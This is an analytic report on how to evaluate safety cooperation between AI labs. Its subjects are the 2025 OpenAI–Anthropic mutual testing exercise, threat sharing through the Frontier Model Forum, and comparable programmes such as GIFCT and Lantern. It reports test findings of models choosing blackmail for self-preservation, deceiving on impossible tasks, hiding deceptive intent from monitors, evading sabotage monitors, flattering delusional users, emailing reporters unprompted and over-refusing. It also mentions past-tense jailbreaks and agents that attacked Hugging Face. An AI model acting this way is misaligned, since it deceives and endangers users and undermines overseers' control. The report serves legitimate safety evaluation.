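| INPO | INPO's inspection teams | A report to the NRC, worse insurance terms | The NRC, which can shut a plant | All US nuclear operators |
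| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Airlines and the FAA study accidents together | None of its own | The FAA, which can make rules | Most of the US airline industry |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Outside testers and auditors | Undefined | None at launch | Three companies |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor for each company | None | None with power to enforce it | Six companies |

### What the law already requires

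The law covered 13% of the activities that made up Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures in Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft. If companies obey the law, the share of the programme that could add anything fell from 87% to 25%. This may be another reason why certification had no visible effect, since by 2005 non-members had to do most of the same things.

American states have begun to do the same with AI. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, which can fine them if they don't. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

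These laws already cover much of what the Authority and the Accord would call for. A developer that reports an incident to the Authority in 2027 will often have had to report it to California or New York too, so most of the benefit of that report would have come without the Authority. The Accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so for a company that would otherwise have waited for the Illinois requirement, the Accord adds about a year of audits.

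A voluntary body can make a law work better. A state that requires audits needs to know who is competent to do them, and the Authority plans to set qualifications for auditors. If Illinois adopted good qualifications from the Authority that it would not have written itself, the improvement in its audits would be part of the Authority's added value. An evaluator who excluded everything the law requires would miss this improvement.

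The companies' programmes may also affect which laws pass. Some critics of Responsible Care, drawing on the association's confidential documents, argue that it was a publicity effort meant to prevent stricter regulation. If the Authority persuades lawmakers that AI companies can police themselves, its effects should be judged against a baseline that includes the laws they would otherwise have passed. People could be less safe than they would have been without the Authority, even if it runs every test it promises.

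## The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first major one of its kind between AI labs.

Newer models have since replaced all six that the companies tested, so the results no longer describe current models. They can still help to show whether competitors learn anything from testing each other's models that they would not have learned alone.

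### How the companies ran the tests

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

All six models were already on the market. The testers used them through each company's API, the interface that connects outside software to a model. They did not test products such as ChatGPT, which can add instructions and filters. Both companies also relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests. In ordinary use, a filter might have stopped some of the dangerous answers the testers received.

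Neither company tried to make exact comparisons, since each had more experience with its own models and had built its tools around them. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), explains that Anthropic left out OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, o3-pro, because it did not work with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning.

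### Anthropic's findings

Anthropic did much of its testing with an AI auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual tendency to refuse requests. The auditor started from 250 short prompts, playing users and inventing situations for the models to handle. Claude Opus 4 then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

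Misuse was the most serious problem. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests if their standing instructions encouraged it, giving detailed advice on making bombs and planning attacks on dams, for example. A direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 helped less often, and Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 even less. But o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

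Bowman and colleagues also used a second AI auditor, which chose its own ways of probing the models and examined each one 50 times. It found a broadly similar pattern, except that o3 no longer did better than the Claude models, so even within one company, o3's relative standing depended on which auditor tested it.

All the models sometimes flattered users, although o3 did so least. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to be having delusions. It would usually suggest getting help at first, then start agreeing with the user after a few turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to this. Even o3 supported a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible belief that an oncologist was poisoning them.

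Anthropic tested self-preservation with fictional situations in which a model could choose to blackmail someone. OpenAI's o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to change the situations for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other models. It gave no figures for its broader tests of deception and self-preservation because the auditor often failed to set up the complicated situations properly.

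All the models occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 ran a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters after finding that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per person than the slums. Anthropic considered this worrying because a model might do the same after misunderstanding the situation.

### OpenAI's findings

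The two Claude models were good at keeping to a business's standing instructions when users tried to talk them out of it. Both earned a perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret, as o3 did, and they slightly outperformed o3 when users pressed them to break other instructions. However, OpenAI's testers had developed those conversations by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which may partly explain why Claude did well.

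OpenAI tested jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. The two Claude models resisted most of these attempts but were weakest against questions put in the past tense. For instance, both listed tactics for promoting racism when asked which ones had worked in the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted past-tense questions better.

In another test, models had to act as maths tutors without giving students the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to sympathy or outside authority, but was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. A developer that based its tests on one model's failures could easily miss the other's.

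OpenAI also tested the models on factual questions without web access. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer, so they gave more correct answers but also more false ones. On one of the tests, o3 and the Claude models had a similar ratio of right to wrong answers. For illustration, one model might answer 30 of 100 questions and get 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. The second gives 35 more correct answers and 35 more false ones, and whether that is better depends on how much harm a false answer does.

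OpenAI tested for deception in 13 situations it had designed with Apollo Research, running each model 100 times in each. One situation gave the model an impossible programming task to see whether it would claim to have finished. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. OpenAI also noticed that o3 usually stated in its reasoning that it planned to lie. Opus 4 often avoided such language even as it misled people, which would make it harder to monitor.

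### What the tested companies already knew

A finding adds less if the tested company already knew about the problem. Neither company published a list of the flaws it knew about before the exercise, so the best available evidence is what each said afterwards.

| Finding | What the companies said about it | Bearing on added value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests | OpenAI said this matched work it was already doing | Already known |
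| OpenAI's models flattered users | OpenAI said it was already making a major effort on this | Already known |
| OpenAI's reasoning models were generally safer than its other models | OpenAI said it had found similar results internally | Already known |
| o3 and o4-mini sometimes chose blackmail | OpenAI said it already tracked self-preservation, but did not discuss this result | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders | OpenAI welcomed the unusual tests as confirmation that its models behave well | New test, but no flaw acknowledged |
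| The Claude models were open to some jailbreaks | Anthropic said it had new evidence on robustness, without details | Possibly new |
| The Claude models refused many factual questions | Anthropic did not comment | Unclear |
| Opus 4's reasoning made deception hard to spot | Anthropic did not comment | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models often made mistakes when using tools | Anthropic blamed its own test setup | Fault in the tester's method |
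| The Claude models scored below o3 on jailbreaks | OpenAI blamed most of the gap on its automatic grader | Fault in the tester's method |

Neither company clearly said it had learned about any of the flaws in the table from the other. Anthropic came closest when Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had helped them learn about limitations in Anthropic's own models, but they did not name any.

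A company may have reasons to say it was already working on a flaw that its rival reported. Admitting that the rival found it first sounds worse, and customers may not like to hear that the company sold a model with a flaw it hadn't noticed. A company may also thank its partner for new insights out of politeness. Only internal records from before the exercise could show whether a finding was new to the company.

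OpenAI's response to the whistleblowing tests is a little odd, because it treated the results as reassuring when Anthropic had found that all the models occasionally did something it considered worrying. The companies may disagree about how a model should behave when it finds evidence of serious harm. If so, a common standard might resolve the disagreement, but further testing would not.

### Faults in the tests themselves

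The best-documented findings were about the tests themselves. Anthropic had built its main test setup for Claude and made the models write their tool requests as ordinary text. OpenAI's models were not used to this format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations. Most often, a model claimed to use a tool but stopped before doing so. Someone who read only the conversation might have taken this for dishonesty.

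A related problem affected Anthropic's sabotage test, in which a model tries to complete a harmful task without a monitoring program noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which made them look more dangerous. But Anthropic's setup did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how capable the models were in that setup rather than to any special skill at hiding sabotage.

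OpenAI's grader misjudged some polite refusals. In one test, a landlord wanted to turn away families and disabled people without breaking the law. The grader correctly passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but wrongly failed Opus 4, which instead explained how to screen all tenants by the same lawful criteria. Such errors affected every model but were more common with the Claude models, so the grader probably worked better on the refusal style of OpenAI's own models.

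These discoveries could lead to better tests, which could uncover more flaws in later models. Bowman and colleagues say the work helped them improve their tools, and OpenAI says it re-examined some of its tests. But the testing company gets this benefit just by trying its tests on unfamiliar models, even if the other company doesn't agree to it or run any tests in return.

### What the agreement made possible

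Comparing the exercise with no contact between the companies would overstate its added value, because each could have bought access to the other's models and run many of the same tests on its own. Anthropic had already published the blackmail results for OpenAI's models in a separate research post. It was also preparing to release several of its tests, which OpenAI could then have run itself.

The relaxed filters provided under the agreement probably made the most difference to the tests of misuse and jailbreaks, where a filter might have blocked a question before the model could answer it. They would have made little difference to tests of flattery or factual knowledge. OpenAI can switch off its own filters, so it gained from Anthropic's access only if Anthropic asked questions that OpenAI's testers had not.

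The companies also shared their results with each other before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings about how the models worked. There is no sign that either company used this opportunity to soften the criticism, and both published results favorable to the other's models. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude was the best at following instructions in the right order of priority.

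Publishing on the same day may have made such openness easier. If Anthropic alone had announced that GPT-4.1 would help plan a terrorist attack, people might have dismissed it as advertising. Because each company tested the other, neither could easily be accused of attacking a competitor. The reports may also have helped outsiders. VentureBeat wrote that the companies hoped more transparency would help businesses choose between models, although OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions from the results.

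An agreement can also protect a tester's access. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's API access, apparently over an unrelated matter. A company that tests a rival's models as an ordinary customer risks losing access halfway through.

Outsiders cannot buy some kinds of access, such as access to unreleased models or to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. An agreement could have added the most by providing this access, since outsiders had no other way to do the work that required it. But the 2025 exercise covered only released models, and Anthropic did not have access to the private reasoning.

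### What changed afterwards

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, about a month after the testing ended and before the companies published their results. It reported that GPT-5 was much better at avoiding flattery, false answers and misuse, all of which the exercise had covered. But OpenAI did not say that the exercise had contributed. It credited part of the progress on misuse to a new training method and said that it had already been working on flattery. A month was also very little time to act on Anthropic's results. Most or all of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without the exercise.

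Anthropic similarly reported that, in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and moderately better at avoiding flattery. It had also changed Claude's standing instructions to reduce flattery. Misuse and flattery were the subjects of Anthropic's tests, while OpenAI had concentrated on instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and deception, so Anthropic could have seen the need for these improvements from its own results for Opus 4.

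Neither company identified a change it had made to a model because of the other's findings. Both said the exercise had helped them with their tests, but neither described how a specific test had changed. It is quite possible that engineers fixed something after reading their rival's report, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

### The agreement that may not have been signed

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement to test each other's models again. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* relayed details from a person familiar with the talks. Early in 2026, the companies and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding contract. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to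 keep the other's data. Both companies declined to comment.

Accounts of what happened next differ. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relied on a podcast's summary of the news. SBS said only that it was unclear whether the companies had completed the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have published a second round of results.

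The proposed contract left out unreleased models, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face attack, so even a signed contract would not have let Anthropic test that model before the attack. Anthropic might have found warning signs in an earlier model, but that would have been much less direct protection.

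Elon Musk has suggested that rival labs review each other's models before release. Testing at that stage could prevent harm before the public uses a model, so it might add far more than testing a released one. It also carries more legal risk. Ehsan points out that if a rival warns a company about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes written evidence that the company knew about the danger. A company can avoid creating that evidence by never asking for an outside opinion.

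A rival with plenty of access could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, known as distillation. The promise not to keep data may have been meant to prevent this, though either company would find it hard to check that the other had complied.

The companies may be cooperating in other ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That does not show that they had tested one another's models again.

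More outside testing exists now than at the time of the exercise, and a repeat would have to add something to it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for its own public tests of both developers' models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and data. However, AI companies still do much of the safety testing of their models internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

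### How much the exercise added

One argument for mutual testing is that no single team will think of every useful test, and the exercise offers some evidence for this. OpenAI said that Anthropic had tried situations outside OpenAI's usual priorities, and the maths tutor test showed that models from different companies can fail in opposite ways. If the companies had published full lists of the flaws each found, researchers could have used the overlap to estimate how many flaws both had missed.

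But a rival's tests may find fewer flaws than this argument suggests. Many of OpenAI's tests targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail situations around Claude's known problems. Reusing old tests on a new model takes little effort but can miss flaws that only the new model has. Anthropic's AI auditors could respond to whatever a model did, which makes them better suited to testing an unfamiliar one.

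The exercise also set a precedent by showing that two competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results without obvious serious harm. The contract talks in 2026 suggest that both companies thought the idea was worth pursuing. The exercise has not yet led to regular testing of unreleased models, but if it does, that could be worth much more than anything the companies found in 2025.

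The main argument against the exercise is that nobody can verify what it achieved. There was no control group, such as a similar pair of companies that did not test each other's models. Everything known about the effects comes from the two participants, who had an interest in presenting the exercise as useful and their own models as safe. The companies also published only a selection of the conversations, so the public can't check the results for most of them.

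The effort involved is just as hard to estimate. OpenAI said the tests were generally straightforward to run, while Bowman and colleagues wrote that coordinating with another developer takes "substantial logistical investment". Neither company disclosed how many people took part or how long they spent on it. The only detailed figure is for Anthropic's second AI auditor, which took about half an hour per session. At 50 sessions for each of six models, it ran for around 150 hours, excluding the time people spent building it and reading its reports.

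Anthropic seemed to doubt that mutual testing was the best use of its staff. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of their testing, and thought that publishing tests could reach more developers with less effort. A company could also do both, publishing most of its tests and saving mutual testing for models and information that outsiders can't get, the area where the 2025 exercise did least.

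## Records of threat information shared between companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have published only one round of mutual testing, but they also exchange warnings with other rivals through the Frontier Model Forum. If one developer discovers a new jailbreak, the others can check whether it works on their models too. These exchanges should be easier to measure than joint research, because each warning has a sender, a recipient and a date.

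### What the Forum's members share

All the Forum's members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent a year settling its scope with their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model less safe or secure, including those that jailbreaks exploit.
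- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. A company might share details of the attackers or their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Sharing is confidential, and at first only members of the Frontier Model Forum could take part. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the information, all related to safety or security. For instance, a company may train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival reported, but may not use the report to win over the rival's customers. Sharing is also voluntary, so members can benefit from others' warnings without sharing their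 own.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum added that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but didn't describe any.

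The Forum did not say how many items its members had shared, how many were new to the companies that received them, how quickly those companies used them, or what changed as a result. Members have good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but attackers would learn little from yearly totals. Without those totals, nobody outside the Forum can tell whether the agreement regularly prevents attacks or has only occasionally been useful.

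However, the total number of warnings sent would not be enough on its own. The Forum cautions that companies can share too much and burden one another with "low-value noise". If it judged members by how many warnings they sent, they could improve their scores by sending more noise.

Some shared information would also have reached rivals without the agreement. While preparing the agreement, the Forum alerted researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on attackers. Those researchers could have read the publications themselves, so the alerts probably saved them some time at most.

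### Sharing evidence of copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share signs of distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Sharing threat information could well help the companies catch copying that each would miss alone. If a Chinese developer splits its questions between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it may look like an ordinary large customer to each. By comparing suspicious accounts, the companies could see that the accounts belong to one operation.

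The companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. US officials estimate that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profits each year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the effort mainly as a defence of the companies' prices and revenue.

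Sharing threat information may also improve safety. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported that the companies worry that imitations could threaten national security. An imitation might, for example, answer dangerous questions that the original model refuses. But an evaluator couldn't measure safety by the profits saved. Not all of those profits would even count as a gain, because some would come from customers who would otherwise have bought a cheaper model.

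The companies' readiness to share evidence of copying is weak evidence that they would share embarrassing failures. A company that reports distillation is the victim and loses little by telling others. If its model had helped someone make a nerve agent, reporting that would mean admitting a serious failure to its closest competitors, who might use it against the company. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that information sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. An evaluator should therefore count warnings about copying separately, since a large number of them could hide a lack of failure reports.

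### Terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database that technology companies use to recognise terrorist images and videos. It contains hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from files. When one company adds a video's hash, others can look for copies on their own platforms without exchanging the video.

GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* reported that the number of distinct items in the database had grown. This is a better measure than the number of hashes, because one video can have several. But it still counts what companies shared, not what they removed. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) gives no figure for the database.

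That summary does report that GIFCT activated its emergency procedure 14 times in 2025, up from seven the year before. The procedure helps companies respond when an attack has an online side, such as a video the attacker posts. The increase could mean that there were more attacks, or that GIFCT used the procedure more readily after revising it that year, so it doesn't show that the procedure became more effective.

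Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including Anthropic. As more companies use the database, each correct entry becomes more useful, but a mistake could also lead several platforms to remove the same harmless video. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* led to recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent, which GIFCT planned to carry out in 2025.

### Child abuse

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, publishes more detailed figures for Lantern, its programme against child sexual abuse. Companies use Lantern to share signals, such as a suspicious account name, a web address or the hash of an image. A company that receives a signal must investigate it before acting.

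By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled, including three financial institutions. This table combines figures from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*:

| | Signals shared in 2025 | Acted on in 2024 | Acted on in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 6,941 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
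| Images, videos and other content | 369,230 (hashes) | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | – | – |

Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025 and took about 77,000 actions. A single signal can lead to several actions or to none, so the ratio of actions to signals is not a success rate. In one case, the payments company Block used signals from Meta to find 18 accounts that it linked to suspected sales of abuse material.

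Companies shared nearly as many signals through Lantern in 2025 as in the previous two years combined. But they acted on 69% fewer accounts and 80% fewer web addresses than in 2024, even though more companies reported their results. The Tech Coalition says that companies shared fewer signals about accounts, and that some signals may have concerned old activity that recipients had already dealt with. Companies were also still changing how they tracked results. The number of signals alone therefore doesn't show how well Lantern was working.

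The fall is also easy to miss in the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026), which highlights more than 350,000 actions, the total since 2023. Only about 22% of those took place in 2025.

The Tech Coalition describes the 2025 actions as "net new outcomes" because they exclude anything the sending company did on its own platform. But the recipient might have found the same account without the signal. In one case, signals from Meta matched some accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. The Tech Coalition plans to start recording such matches in 2026, which would help an evaluator estimate how many of the actions would have happened without Lantern.

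It also calls its figures the "minimum confirmed impact", since companies report results voluntarily and some may have left actions out. Companies may well have taken at least that many actions, but Lantern's added value could still be much smaller than the figures suggest. An offender who loses one account can also open another. In the case that Meta shared with Roblox and Discord, Roblox found new accounts linked to a user it had already banned.

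Lantern probably adds the most when the company receiving a signal sees a different part of the crime from the company that sent it. Block can see payments but not the messages in which people arrange them, so it would have struggled to recognise the 18 accounts by itself. Western Union said that signals about sextortion, in which offenders blackmail victims with sexual images, were particularly useful because it gets very few such leads from the police.

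AI companies might benefit from sharing in the same way if an attacker used one developer's model to choose a target and another's to write the malicious code, since each request could look harmless on its own. Two developers that see the same attackers using the same jailbreaks would learn less from each other.

### How much of a warning is new

Computer security researchers have developed better ways to measure what a recipient gains from shared warnings. They study threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses attackers use or the hashes of malicious files.

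Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes. Some of their data came from ThreatExchange, the Meta platform that Lantern now runs on. They measured how much of feed A would be new to someone who already had feed B:

share of A that is new = items in A but not in B / all items in A

One feed listed 10,142 addresses from which attackers had tried to guess passwords. A larger feed contained 93% of them, so only about 710 were new to the larger feed's subscribers. The larger feed had also been first to list 88% of the addresses in both feeds, so the smaller one gave those subscribers an earlier warning about at most another 1,130 or so. In total, the smaller feed gave them at most about 1,840 addresses that were either new or early.

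That feed was unusual, because most items appeared in only one feed. This was true of 88% of the addresses linked to password guessing and more than 97% of those linked to spam or malicious software.

A unique item can be a valuable discovery or a mistake. In the largest feed of file hashes, more than 99.99% of the items were unique. But when Li and colleagues checked a sample with VirusTotal, a service that combines over 70 antivirus scanners, about half the files were not flagged as malicious by any scanner. Some may have been threats aimed specifically at Facebook that the scanners missed, and others may have been harmless. Other feeds listed addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox, which a company could not block without disrupting its own work.

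Feeds can also contain many unique items and still miss most attacks. To estimate coverage, the researchers used a network of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so the network is good at detecting computers that scan the internet for weaknesses. It detected 20.7 million scanners in three months, and all the scanning feeds together had listed fewer than 2% of them.

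Expensive threat feeds also overlapped little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading vendors in a market where a subscription typically costs $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4% of the items they listed for each group appeared in both feeds.

Suppose two vendors each find 52 of a group's addresses and four are on both lists, for a total of 100 different addresses. The second vendor has found about 8% of the addresses the first found. If it is equally good at finding the rest, the group has about 680 addresses, and the two vendors together have missed 85% of them. The true total and the share missed could both be lower, because vendors with different customers would find different addresses even if they missed few. In either case, a buyer would learn a lot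 from a second feed but still couldn't rely on the two for complete protection.

The Forum could compare its members' lists of jailbreaks in this way, but it would first have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Computers can match internet addresses exactly, but an attacker can reword the same jailbreak in hundreds of ways. If the Forum counted each wording separately, almost every warning would seem new.

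### How much earlier a warning arrives

A warning can also be useful if the recipient would have found the problem later on its own. The lead time is how much earlier the recipient fixes the problem than it would have without the warning.

Suppose lab A tells lab B about a jailbreak 14 days before B would have found it. B gains 14 days if it fixes the jailbreak as quickly as it would fix one found by its own staff. If the warning sits unread for 10 days, B gains only 4. The Forum would therefore need to record when the recipient acts on a warning as well as when the sender shares it.

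Bouwman and colleagues compared the threat feeds of two vendors. When an item appeared in both, one vendor listed it more than a month after the other on average, though this figure rests on only a few dozen items. If the vendors had warned each other, customers of the slower one could have had weeks of extra protection.

Researchers cannot observe when a company would have found something by itself, so they must estimate it. Li and colleagues used the date when another feed, or their network of unused addresses, first detected the same item. For AI, an evaluator could use the date when a jailbreak first appeared in public, because the recipient would probably have learned of it soon afterwards.

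Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat feeds and found that they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting every threat. They preferred small, carefully chosen feeds and worried little about what those feeds missed. AI companies also have few people who can judge whether a jailbreak is dangerous, so checking a warning, even a new one, can delay their work on a more serious flaw.

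### Attacks that the recipient would have blocked anyway

Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, came closer to measuring added value by checking whether existing defences had already detected the threats being shared. They studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared warnings about criminals exploiting the pandemic. Other abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the websites on the group's blocklist when the group added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

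The group was therefore most useful when it kept to its original purpose, but at most 3.6% of its list concerned COVID-19, partly because of its quality checks. The group checked members' submissions with VirusTotal and rejected many websites that did not meet its strict threshold. This kept false alarms low but favoured websites that the security industry had already noticed. The Forum could have the same problem if it passed on only jailbreaks that several members had confirmed.

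Existing defences may stop a threat even if nobody knows about it. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI's o3 resisted forbidden questions reworded in the past tense better than Anthropic's Claude models did. If Anthropic had warned OpenAI about this trick, the warning might have been new and early, but it would have done little to make o3 safer.

In a made-up example, lab A sends lab B 100 jailbreaks in a year:

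| | Jailbreaks |
| --- | --- |
| A sends to B | 100 |
| B did not already know about | 40 |
| B's existing safeguards would not have stopped | 10 |
| Attackers would have used against B before B found and fixed them | 4 |

Company A could report sending company B 100 warnings about jailbreaks, and B could confirm that 40 were new to it. But if B's safeguards would have stopped 30 of those anyway, and B would have fixed another six before anyone used them, the warnings protected B from only four jailbreaks. Even those four warnings might have prevented no harm overall if the attackers switched to another company's model.

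## How a joint safety programme between AI labs could be evaluated

To tell which of lab A's 100 warnings made a difference, an evaluator has to know what lab B would have done without them. The easiest way to find out is to ask lab B's staff.

### Asking the participants

American hospitals, charities and local agencies often run health programmes together, and their funders have assumed that they achieve more this way than they would separately. *Partnership Synergy* (Lasker, Weiss and Miller, 2001) pointed out that nobody could test this assumption without a way to measure the advantage of collaborating. It proposed measuring "synergy", or how well a partnership combines its members' knowledge, skills and points of view.

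In a national survey, 815 people in 63 partnerships then answered questions about synergy. The survey also covered six possible reasons some partnerships had more synergy than others: leadership, administration, efficiency, nonfinancial resources, difficulty involving partners, and problems in the local community. Leadership and efficiency were most closely related to synergy.

*Measuring partnership synergy and functioning* explains that evaluators can observe synergy earlier than a programme's final results and connect it more directly to how the partners work together. This matters for AI safety, where the final result may be the absence of a disaster.

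But the survey recorded what participants believed. The same people rated their leaders and their synergy, so anyone who was fond of a partnership would probably have rated both highly. The survey also had no comparison group of organisations that worked alone, so it can suggest which partnerships work better than others, but not whether any of them achieves more than its members would separately. Partners can get on well and still produce little, and *Theorising collaboration practice* uses the term "collaborative inertia" for the disappointing results that joint work often produces.

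Evaluators of business grants ask more directly what the firm would have done without the programme. The firm can usually answer that it would have done the same project anyway, later, on a smaller scale or not at all. In the two-lab example, B repaired 19 flaws that only A had found. B might say that without the programme it would have repaired four of them just as soon, five three months later and the other ten not within the year. On those answers, the programme produced ten extra repairs within the year and led B to repair another five three months sooner.

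Partners have reasons to overstate the programme's benefits. They usually want it to continue, and they know which answers will help. AI developers can also use a voluntary programme that seems to work as an argument against stricter laws. Even an honest engineer may overestimate the benefits, because she will remember a warning from a partner lab but won't know that she would have read about the same problem in a paper a month later. She also won't see what a third lab lost when its researchers left to join the programme.

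A company may exaggerate what a joint programme achieved overall but play down each flaw its rival found. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI said it was already working on several of the problems Anthropic had found. An evaluator could reduce both biases by asking the company's engineers about one flaw at a time, and by mixing the rival's findings with some from the company's own staff without revealing who found which.

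### Following one fix through the records

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that have no comparison group. The evaluator writes down the chain of events through which the programme should work, gathers evidence for each link, and looks for other explanations of the result. She then looks for more evidence on the weakest links. Documents are useful evidence here because they are harder to distort than memories.

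For a shared jailbreak, the chain might begin with lab A finding the jailbreak and describing it well enough for someone else to reproduce. An engineer at lab B reads the description, confirms that the jailbreak works on B's model, and changes the model or its filters. The change remains in the released version, and an attacker who later tries the jailbreak fails. If the evaluator finds that most warnings have no effect because nobody at B reads them, she has learned something useful without estimating a baseline. But contribution analysis only supports a judgement about whether the programme helped, not an estimate of how much.

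Process tracing examines a single case in more detail. Political scientists use it to work out why a particular war or reform happened. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator asks how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

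An evaluator might start with even odds that lab B fixed a flaw because lab A reported it. She then finds that B first recorded the flaw two days after A's report. The chance of such close timing might be 80% if B acted on the report, but perhaps only 10% if B found the flaw by itself. The timing therefore raises the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

She then looks for A's own example prompts in the material that B used for the repair. Finding them would almost prove that B used the report, because B probably wouldn't have had them otherwise. Evaluators call this smoking-gun evidence. Not finding them would be much weaker evidence that B didn't use the report, because B might have written fresh examples. If B would have reused the prompts 60% of the time when acting on the report and 2% of the time otherwise, their absence only lowers the probability that B acted on the report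 from 89% to 77%.

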